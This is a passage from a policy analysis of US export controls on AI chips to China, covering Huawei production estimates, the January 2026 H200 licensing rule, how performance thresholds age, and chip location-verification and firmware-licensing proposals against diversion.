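Much of the uncertainty comes from Huawei's production. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025. AI Frontiers cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 800,000. McGuire cites a lower estimate from the same firm, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, which reflects Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If each chip does 60% of an H100's work, the difference between 200,000 and 800,000 chips is 360,000 H100-equivalents, more than all but one of the allowances in the table. Analysts also have to estimate how many chips smugglers bring in and how long old ones last.

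The limit on quality would be easier to set because Huawei publishes specifications, but specifications can be misleading. In practice, the 910C falls further short of the H100 than its TPP suggests. An American chip with the same TPP as the 910C but the efficiency of the H100 would therefore do about 30% more work than the 910C.

It is also unclear whether China can make the 910C in quantity. Huawei obtained so many dies from TSMC that McGuire thinks few or none of the finished chips may contain dies from Chinese factories. In that case, the limit should follow a weaker chip. Switching to Huawei's later Ascend 950 would lower the TPP limit by a third, and moving to the Ascend 960, due in 2027, would then double it. A limit tied to Chinese chips is meant to rise as China catches up, but exporters could find the changes hard to plan for.

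China could also try to influence the numbers. If it wanted more imports, it would exaggerate the quality of Huawei's best chip, which would raise the limit on what Nvidia could sell, and understate how many chips Huawei makes, which would leave more room under the ceiling. If it wanted to protect Huawei from competition, it would do the opposite. Nvidia would have the same interests as a Chinese buyer, so US officials could not simply rely on its view of Huawei. Phillips-Robins and Tan would count only chips that China makes in commercial quantities, so that a company could not raise the limit with a few fast prototypes. The quality limit would then also depend on production estimates.

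They also doubt that an annual intelligence assessment would work. American spy agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and an error would affect a whole year of orders for chips that last several years. In their view, officials have to decide whether selling too much or losing sales unnecessarily would be worse, and choose the ratio accordingly.

### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. An application to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau gets case-by-case review if it meets several conditions:

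- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- The chip is commercially available in the United States.
- The total TPP of that product sent to China and Macau is at most 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment and confirms the specifications.
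- The exports neither delay American orders nor take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.

Exporters must also show that the chips are not for military users and that the buyer will keep such users from renting them remotely.

The next table compares four chips with the limits. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. AMD rates its MI325X at about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. The figures for the B30A, the chip Nvidia planned for China, are based on its speed, which is half that of a B300, and on McGuire's comparison of its memory with the H200's.

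| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B30A | about 28,000 | about 4,000 | No |

The H200 is about 25% below each limit. The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, so BIS evidently chose 21,000 to include it, just as it had set a limit in 2022 at the level of an existing product.

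This time a designer could not take advantage of that by building a chip for China just under the limit, because shipments of each chip to China are capped at 50% of its American sales volume. To send 100,000 of a new chip to China, Nvidia would first have to sell 200,000 of it to American customers, who can buy much faster chips. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, although the detailed conditions do not repeat that date. IAPS expects only the H200 and the MI325X to benefit from the rule.

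However, the conditions apply only to chips that need a license, so Nvidia can still design products for China that fall below the ordinary thresholds. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. The volume limit in the January rule does not cover this order, which was worth more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 per card.

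The testing requirement guards against sellers understating a chip's performance. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale and must check interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity as well as the two figures that the rule limits. Testing also allows the US government to charge a 25% tariff on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the law firm Covington (2026) explains that direct shipments from abroad to China remain under a presumption of denial, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing.

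### How the volume limit grows

The 50% limit covers all sales since the product's launch, so the number of chips allowed can rise but never fall. Every two H200s that Nvidia sells in the United States allow it to send one more to China. Each product has its own limit, so Nvidia's exports of the H200 do not reduce what AMD can send.

Estimates of how many chips this would allow vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that China could acquire the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice what it expected Chinese factories to produce that year. AI Frontiers estimated that the rule might permit as many as 2 million. Nvidia must give BIS its American sales figures with each application, but outsiders can only estimate them.

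If, as before, the United States has 12 million H100-equivalents and China has a tenth as much, another 900,000 H200s in China would reduce the US lead in total TPP from 10:1 to less than 6:1, and 2 million would reduce it to less than 4:1. BIS wrote that the rule's conditions should keep a destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That is a much weaker goal than Moolenaar's, and the rule sets no target for the size of the US lead.

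If the government later allowed exports of newer chips on the same terms, the limit would do even less to preserve the lead. American buyers have bought far more computing power in newer chips than in H200s, so half of that volume would add much more to China's total.

### The arguments over the H200

The administration argued that exporting American technology was the best way to win the AI competition because it would increase American chipmakers' market share while preserving the US lead in hardware. Officials planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the most advanced ones. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, added that China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips anyway, so the American ban had been helping Chinese chipmakers.

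Nvidia called the January rule "a thoughtful balance that is great for America" (Moretti, *U.S. chip policy on China*, 2026). In April 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia also had a large commercial interest in the sales.

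McGuire made the opposing case for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, before BIS published the terms. McGuire calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Under assumptions at the high end of public estimates, Huawei would produce less than 3% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 1% in 2027. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. McGuire concluded that Huawei did not threaten Nvidia's position and that its weakness showed the controls were working.

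McGuire then considered what would happen if Nvidia sent China 3 million H200s in 2026. China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a data center almost three times the size of xAI's Colossus.

The January rule was likely to allow fewer than the assumed 3 million chips, but the argument holds at lower volumes. In McGuire's main scenario, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, with a combined TPP of about 10 billion. The 900,000 H200s in CNAS's estimate have a combined TPP of about 14 billion, so they would more than double the new computing power China could get from Huawei alone.

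The H200's age, which the administration points to, has little bearing on how much computing power the chips provide in quantity. AI Frontiers notes that many of the largest AI supercomputers still use H200s. It also finds that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, so the chip would probably not count as only a marginal improvement under Moolenaar's proposal.

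McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* called the January rule "strategically incoherent and unenforceable." CNAS likewise described the rule's safeguards as almost entirely unenforceable. The condition on foundry capacity illustrates the problem. When factories are full, almost any H200 made for China takes up capacity that could have produced a similar chip for an American buyer, so a strict reading would block nearly every export. BIS approved so many exports that it must have read the condition more loosely.

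### Licenses and deliveries

BIS approved export licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. If all the approved chips were H200s, then within five months of the rule's publication BIS had licensed almost as many as CNAS thought the rule allowed. But the records begin before the rule took effect and may include weaker chips.

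The records mark these licenses "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). China was the main obstacle. Covington reported in January that the Chinese government had told companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

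China relaxed its restrictions slightly during the summer. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries. Each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but China required the buyers to keep most of them outside the mainland.

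By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. The unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, so Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips.

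On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips under license in the quarter that ended on October 25. If each chip costs $30,000, that is about 80,000 chips, while the stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or buyers had obtained them some other way.

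These events weaken arguments on both sides. The administration had expected sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but the Chinese government refused most of the chips. McGuire had written that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. China then held back large-scale imports of a much better chip for most of a year. This fits ITIF's view that China wanted to protect its own chipmakers, although it may also have hoped for Nvidia's newest generation. By November 2026, China had not added the large amount of computing power that critics feared, but this was because of Chinese policy, not the 50% limit. China could still release the chips in Hong Kong at any time.

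### Fixing limits in law

The administration moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review without a vote in Congress or a period for public comment. Members of both parties responded with bills to restrict such changes. The Secure and Feasible Exports Chips Act, which senators introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department to refuse licenses for 30 months for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would instead let Congress block individual sales, much as it can with arms exports. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* describes that bill as passed in January 2026, but the vote was in the House Foreign Affairs Committee and did not make it law. BISI warns that chipmakers and their customers could never be sure a license would last if Congress could revoke it.

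A limit in law would stop an administration from loosening the rules as part of a trade deal. It would also be slower to correct, like the notification level for computers that Congress fixed in 1997. If a law had fixed the October 2022 test, BIS could not have acted on its own a year later to close the gap that allowed the H800. Congress could avoid this problem by letting BIS tighten the limit freely and requiring congressional approval only for increases. It would still have to choose what to measure, and a law that fixed TPP alone would leave memory bandwidth unrestricted.

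## How fast each threshold went out of date (2022 to 2026)

Chips keep improving after Congress or BIS sets a performance limit. Between October 2022 and January 2026, BIS changed the limits for China three times, about once every 13 months. The MTOPS limit on computers changed at a similar pace from 1996 to 2002, though always upward.

| Rule | Product that fitted it | Months until the product appeared | Months until the next rule |
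|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 | 1 | 12 |
| October 2023 | H20 | Less than 1 | 18 |
| April 2025 (notice to companies) | RTX Pro 5500 | 18 at most | 9 |
| January 2026 | H200 and MI325X, with a license | 0 | 10 |

The RTX Pro 5500 may have appeared well before October 2026, when Reuters reported the Chinese orders for it. The H200 and MI325X were already on sale when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the January 2026 rule. The last interval ends with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which concerns data centers more than the speed of single chips. The table leaves out the memory controls of December 2024 and the AI Diffusion Rule because neither changed the limit on finished chips for China.

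Designing a new chip takes years, but Nvidia complied within weeks because it altered chips it already made. CSET reports that Intel did the same to produce Chinese versions of its Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max chips. Such quick redesigns are evidence that a rule had gaps from the start, rather than that hardware progress had overtaken it.

BIS has kept 4,800 as the central threshold in its test for data-center chips since October 2022, though at first it applied only to chips that also had fast interconnect. BIS has revised what else it measures and how it reviews applications. Critics who say that officials must change the number with each hardware generation are wrong about what happened, but leaving it unchanged also had consequences.

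### Falling behind the leading chips

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. As the best chips improve, buyers limited to chips under the threshold fall further behind, and sellers press for a higher limit. Ordinary products also get faster and reach the threshold.

The 4,800 limit was 30% of the H100's TPP in 2022, but it is less than 9% of the TPP of Nvidia's B300, released in 2025. This gap was consistent with US policy in 2022. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had rejected the earlier "sliding scale" approach of staying only a couple of generations ahead, according to remarks a commenter quoted to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The January 2026 rule moved back toward a sliding scale. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the rule opened case-by-case review to chips less advanced than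 the current cutting edge. The H200 met that description because newer chips had overtaken it.

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth curves to Nvidia's data-center chips from 2007 to 2025. Their rates make it possible to calculate how long a threshold set at half the performance of the best chip would stay near that level:

share of the best chip's performance after t years = 0.5 ÷ (1 + annual growth)ᵗ

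| Measure | Annual growth | Share after one year | Months until the share falls to 40% | Months until it falls to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 31% | 5.5 | 17 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 40.8% | 36% | 8 | 24 |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 41% | 13 | 41 |

A speed limit set at half the frontier falls below 40% of the frontier within six months. A limit on memory bandwidth goes out of date less than half as fast, so BIS could revise it less often. In practice, a limit's share of the frontier falls in steps, because Nvidia releases a new generation of chips only every year or two.

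The growth rates are uncertain. In an earlier analysis of 170 devices, Epoch AI estimated that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. At that rate, the threshold would take 27 months to fall to a quarter. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Epoch AI's inclusion of rarely used devices. They also doubt that the fast pace will last, because some recent gains came from using shorter numbers and joining two dies in one package, steps that designers can't repeat indefinitely.

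The study also found that the best chip in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could export before the H200 was approved, and 3.54 times afterward. The ratio would also be 3.54 if the October 2022 test were still in force, because the H800, which that test allowed, has the same TPP as the H200. After three years of revisions, Nvidia could therefore export the same computing speed as under the original test, although exporters now need a license and the H200 has faster memory and interconnect than the H800. If the H200 remained the best chip available to China and leading chips kept improving by 62.3% a year, the ratio would return to 23.6 in just under four years.

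Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gaps last. They note that Britain failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the Industrial Revolution, and that restrictions give Chinese companies an incentive to develop alternatives. These are reasons to expect rival products, but not a higher American limit. An unchanged limit falls further behind the best American chips whatever Huawei does, but it matters less if Huawei catches up.

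### Ordinary processors reach the limit

CSET compared more than 900 AI chip products with the October 2023 test and found that some general-purpose processors already met it. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might need a full license to export to China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors might need to go through the faster notice procedure. The D1 is a weak example of over-inclusion because Tesla designed it for AI training, but the Xeons are ordinary server products.

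BIS probably did not intend the main AI controls to cover such processors. It left them off the list of covered chips but named them in a separate anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time.

Where a manufacturer publishes no AI speed for a processor, CSET calculates it by multiplying the operations each core performs per cycle by the number of cores and the cycles per second. For example, a processor with 60 cores running at 3 billion cycles per second has a TPP of 2,400 if each core performs about 1,670 8-bit operations per cycle. BIS has not specified whether exporters should use the normal clock speed or the higher "boost" speed. If 3 billion is the boost speed and the normal speed is 2.5 billion, the TPP is 2,400 at boost speed but 2,000 at normal speed. With a die of 1,000 square millimetres, the exporter would have to notify BIS only if the boost speed is used.

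Processors are reaching these levels because designers have added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Running a model on the main processor avoids the delay of sending data to a separate AI chip and makes the software easier to write. CSET reports that Alibaba's cloud division advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for inference, and that the South Korean company Naver is replacing Nvidia chips with Xeons for some applications. Because companies use these processors for AI, it is not entirely a mistake that the controls cover them.

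Exempting processors with built-in AI circuits from export controls would give China more hardware for inference and free some of its AI chips for training. If BIS keeps controlling these processors, CSET expects Intel and AMD to sell versions with the AI circuits disabled. Intel permanently disabled one set of instructions in a 2021 desktop processor, though for other reasons. Chinese buyers might also turn to domestic designers such as Loongson in case the rules tighten. Intel could lose substantial sales, since it earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China.

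BIS also controls general-purpose computers that contain a listed chip, so if a common server processor crosses the threshold, the servers built around it need licenses too. In 2023, BIS rejected a request to exempt computers with only one such chip.

### How 4-bit arithmetic changes the score

TPP's correction for bit length removes much of the exaggeration in industry figures. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024 by comparing 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an older chip with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on a newer one, a figure that also assumes sparsity. Under BIS's method, the gain is about 130-fold.

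The correction works less well for the B300. The chip performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, about 3.1 times as many. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits, and BIS uses the higher result. A developer who trains with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers gets no benefit from the extra 20,000, so for them the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, not 3.54 times.

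The choice of format could decide whether BIS presumes denial. Nvidia's planned B30A, with half the B300's speed, has a TPP of about 28,000 at 4 bits, which is above the January 2026 limit of 21,000, but only 18,000 at 8 bits. Nvidia could bring the chip under the limit by slowing only its 4-bit arithmetic, which would not slow most training. The rule's other conditions, including its cap on volume, would still restrict the chip's export.

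The extra speed has some value, because 4-bit numbers can make inference faster and developers may find ways to use them for more of their training. If they do, 56,000 will become a fairer score for the B300, even though the chip has not changed. Long numbers can also distort the score. A processor built for scientific simulation reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 75 trillion 64-bit operations per second, even if it is no faster at the short numbers used in AI. The H100 is already close, at 67 trillion.

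### Three ways to keep a limit current

In October 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised updates to the rules "at least annually," Export Compliance Daily reported. BIS issued further rules in 2024 and January 2025, but the limits on finished chips for China stayed the same for 18 months.

Under a yearly review, companies know when the limit may change but not what the new one will be. They have to commit to designs and factory orders long before they find out. A published date also gives buyers time to stockpile, which is the reason BIS gave in 2023 for not delaying the first rules by six months. Companies had complained about the lack of consultation and warned that small firms might refuse lawful sales because they couldn't understand the rules. BIS responded by simplifying the calculation and giving 30 days' notice of most of the 2023 changes.

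BIS could instead index the limit automatically by publishing a formula, such as half the TPP of the best chip on general sale in the United States. Sellers could then estimate future limits from their own product plans, and officials would not have to negotiate each increase. A formula based on a time lag works much the same way. At 62.3% annual growth, a chip 18 months behind the best has about 48% of its speed, so the Trump administration's plan to sell chips about 18 months old is roughly equivalent to a limit at half the speed of the best chip.

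Indexing is the most predictable of the three remedies, but the computing power allowed in each chip would double about every 17 months. Indexing would also reproduce the flaws of whatever measure it used. With the B300 as the reference chip, a limit of half the frontier would be 18,000 at 8 bits and 28,000 at 4 bits. Nvidia would raise the limit on what it could sell abroad by speeding up 4-bit arithmetic on its best American product. Indexing to Chinese chips avoids this problem but requires estimates of Chinese production.

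The AI Diffusion Rule is a partial precedent for a moving limit. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the rule's computing threshold for controlled AI models as adjustable. BIS never enforced the rule and removed the control on models in November 2026, so companies never had to cope with a moving limit in practice.

Officials can also use wide discretion to decide product by product, as they did with the H20 in April 2025 and do under case-by-case review. Raimondo said they considered chip exports to China "every single day," according to GovCon Exec. Product-by-product decisions are the fastest way to respond to a redesign, and they let officials consider memory, software and the buyer without first writing a formula. But a company cannot tell from a datasheet whether it may sell a chip, and a policy change can leave it with billions of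 dollars of unsold stock, as happened to Nvidia with the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, 18 months after abandoning it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in the meantime companies did not know whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied. Companies that have to check chips for others have asked for more certainty, and in January 2025 BIS gave foundries what it called "objective, bright-line rules."

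An index can keep up with faster chips, but it doesn't account for memory bandwidth becoming more important or ordinary processors starting to do AI work. Officials could index the level of the limit and review each year what it should measure. Sellers would then know roughly how the limit would change, and BIS could still close a gap like the one that allowed the H800.

### What each revision removed

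Frequent revision is a normal part of export control. The 2018 law behind the controls requires the government to keep evaluating their effects, and BIS wrote in 2023 that it would keep reviewing controls based on numerical parameters. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* described the 2023 changes as reflecting the original intention of the 2022 rules. On this view, a revision corrects how the rules pursue an unchanged aim.

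Defenders add that each round took some performance off the market even though Nvidia found a way to comply. This is true of the first three rounds, but their effects differed greatly. The October 2022 rule mainly reduced interconnect speed, the October 2023 rule cut computing speed by 85%, and the April 2025 notice stopped H20 sales for months. The January 2026 rule instead increased the performance available to buyers.

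Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought, but the best chips improved while the October 2023 limits stayed fixed. When the H20 appeared in November 2023, it had 15% of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip. Once the B300 was on sale in 2025, that share had fallen to about 4%, and most of the drop happened without any new rule.

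## Controls on users and uses instead of chips (2022 to 2026)

Sellers can redesign a chip to stay under a performance limit. The government can instead restrict sales based on the buyer and the intended use, as it mostly did for chips before October 2022.

### Company lists and military end use

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a license to send them almost any American product, including chips of any speed. In 2015 BIS listed four Chinese institutions involved in supercomputing, and in 2019 it listed Huawei. A separate rule required licenses for products meant for military use in China, and in 2020 BIS extended that rule to more buyers and more ordinary products, including many common chips.

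Other Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's fastest AI chips freely. In August 2022, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that the A100 would need a license. The department cited the risk of military use but applied the requirement to every buyer in China. Officials and analysts had three main reasons for preferring country-wide limits.

A listed company can buy through a front company or an unlisted subsidiary. BIS listed the server maker Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. In September 2025 it extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended that change for a year as part of a trade truce.

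China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, also complicated controls based on use. A laboratory can buy chips for civilian research and later use them for military work, so even a truthful statement of intended use at the time of sale may soon be out of date.

Officials also cannot easily check what happens after a sale. They need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site, and they can learn little about what a data center's chips are calculating by visiting it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls depend on officials verifying users after the sale but give them no means of doing so.

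A country-wide limit avoids much of this work inside China, but it moves the problem to other countries. Burga argues that a blanket ban has to cover both the target country and every country suspected of helping smugglers, which costs American companies sales and pushes buyers in friendly countries toward non-American suppliers.

### The headquarters rule

The October 2023 rules combined a chip threshold with an end-user control. Exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company would use the chips elsewhere.

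In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its worldwide license system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system four months later, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it did. Until further notice, data-center operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

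The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. BIS can therefore review an application to send H200s to Alibaba in China case by case, but it presumes denial if the same chips are for an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore.

The headquarters rule still depends on chip performance. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) explains that the rule applies to chips and computers in BIS's advanced computing categories, which are defined mainly by TPP and performance density. From November 2023 to April 2025, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could buy H20s without a license, just as its parent could. The rule also doesn't cover a Chinese developer that rents chips from a foreign owner. BIS addressed such rentals separately in November 2026 by limiting remote access.

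### Approved buyers and cloud customers

Under an approved-buyer program, BIS investigates a data-center operator once and then lets it receive many shipments without a separate license for each. In return, the operator accepts security and reporting conditions. BIS opened such a program to data centers in 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule expanded it. Burga points out that operators seeking approval for a particular country under that rule had to be able to verify that their chips had not left that country.

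Cloud providers can check their customers much as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance* describes checks on a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. If one provider refuses a customer, the customer can go to another or split the work among several. To catch large projects, providers could count the chip-hours each customer uses and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

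A limit on chip-hours also has to account for each chip's performance. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization, but about 470 million on H20s. A limit of 70 million chip-hours would therefore allow H20 users less than a sixth as much computing as H100 users. An H100 customer who divided the run equally among four providers would use only 17.5 million chip-hours at each, too few to trigger a warning set at half the limit.

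Controlling the purpose of the work is even harder. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes a May 2025 policy on training AI models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the policy, BIS may put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models for Chinese companies, even if nobody broke an export rule.

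A provider that wants to respect customers' privacy can see only indirect signs of such work. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and recognizing training does not reveal what the model is for.

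### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is after the sale. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometers and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. Slowing the reply only makes the chip appear farther away. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key or find another way to answer from the approved site.

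*Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and notes that the H100's existing security features could sign the replies. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify the building or the user.

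An owner can also disconnect a chip. Burga argues that this would alert officials, since the chip would stop confirming that it was in the right place. But a chip also stops reporting when it breaks or its owner keeps it offline for security, so BIS would need inspectors to follow up.

### Chips that need a license to run

A stronger method would make a smuggled chip stop working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a way to do this by changing the firmware, the chip's built-in software. The regulator issues each chip an operating license, a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is new and meant for it, and permanently records the number so that nobody can reuse the license. It then counts down the allowance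 and stops calculating when none is left.

The license in Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six and a half days of continuous use at 1.8 billion cycles per second, roughly the H100's speed. The owner of a stolen or smuggled chip would soon need a new license, which the regulator could refuse.

The secure memory for recording used licenses may be small. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If it had 100 and each license used one, licenses of six and a half days would use them all up in less than two years. To make the bits last five years, each license would have to cover at least 18 days, so a smuggled chip could run for longer after the regulator stopped issuing it licenses. Alternatively, the chip could request new permission each time it started, but this would complicate the system.

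Petrie estimated that a company could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy the firmware within a year, including on chips it had already sold. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary protections against altered or outdated firmware. The design is vulnerable to physical attacks, although these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A software flaw could be worse, because owners could keep exploiting it by not installing the fix.

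*Hardware-Level Governance* rated these methods in April 2026. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "needs research" means it is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers | Ready | Takes many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Cloud providers refusing customers | Ready | Customers can go to another country or buy chips |
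| Checking cloud customers' identities | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
| Location by signal delay, in software | Near-term | Owners can take chips offline |
| Operating licenses using existing security features | Near-term | Weak against governments with physical access to the chip |
| Operating licenses that resist such governments | Needs research | Years of development |
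| Off-switches built into the hardware | Needs research | Only new chips would have them |

The more pessimistic ratings for operating licenses partly reflect a tougher standard. Petrie wanted to make evasion expensive soon, while *Hardware-Level Governance* also considers whether a system would withstand a foreign government. The paper cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into wide use.

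### Diversion and the response by December 2026

Diversion means getting chips to a buyer or country legally barred from having them, usually through intermediaries. It defeats both chip thresholds and user controls. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

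The main legislative response is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate planned to include it in the annual defense bill. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November.

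The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose among methods such as location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection and return them afterward. Rehman also criticizes the deadlines. The first requirements would be due one year after the bill became law, up from 180 days in the original version, and stronger ones could take about four years.

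The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips, much as Petrie proposed.

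On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds," newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its existing tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date and did not extend the requirement to other foreign buyers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses data from the servers and communication delays to assess where chips are. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

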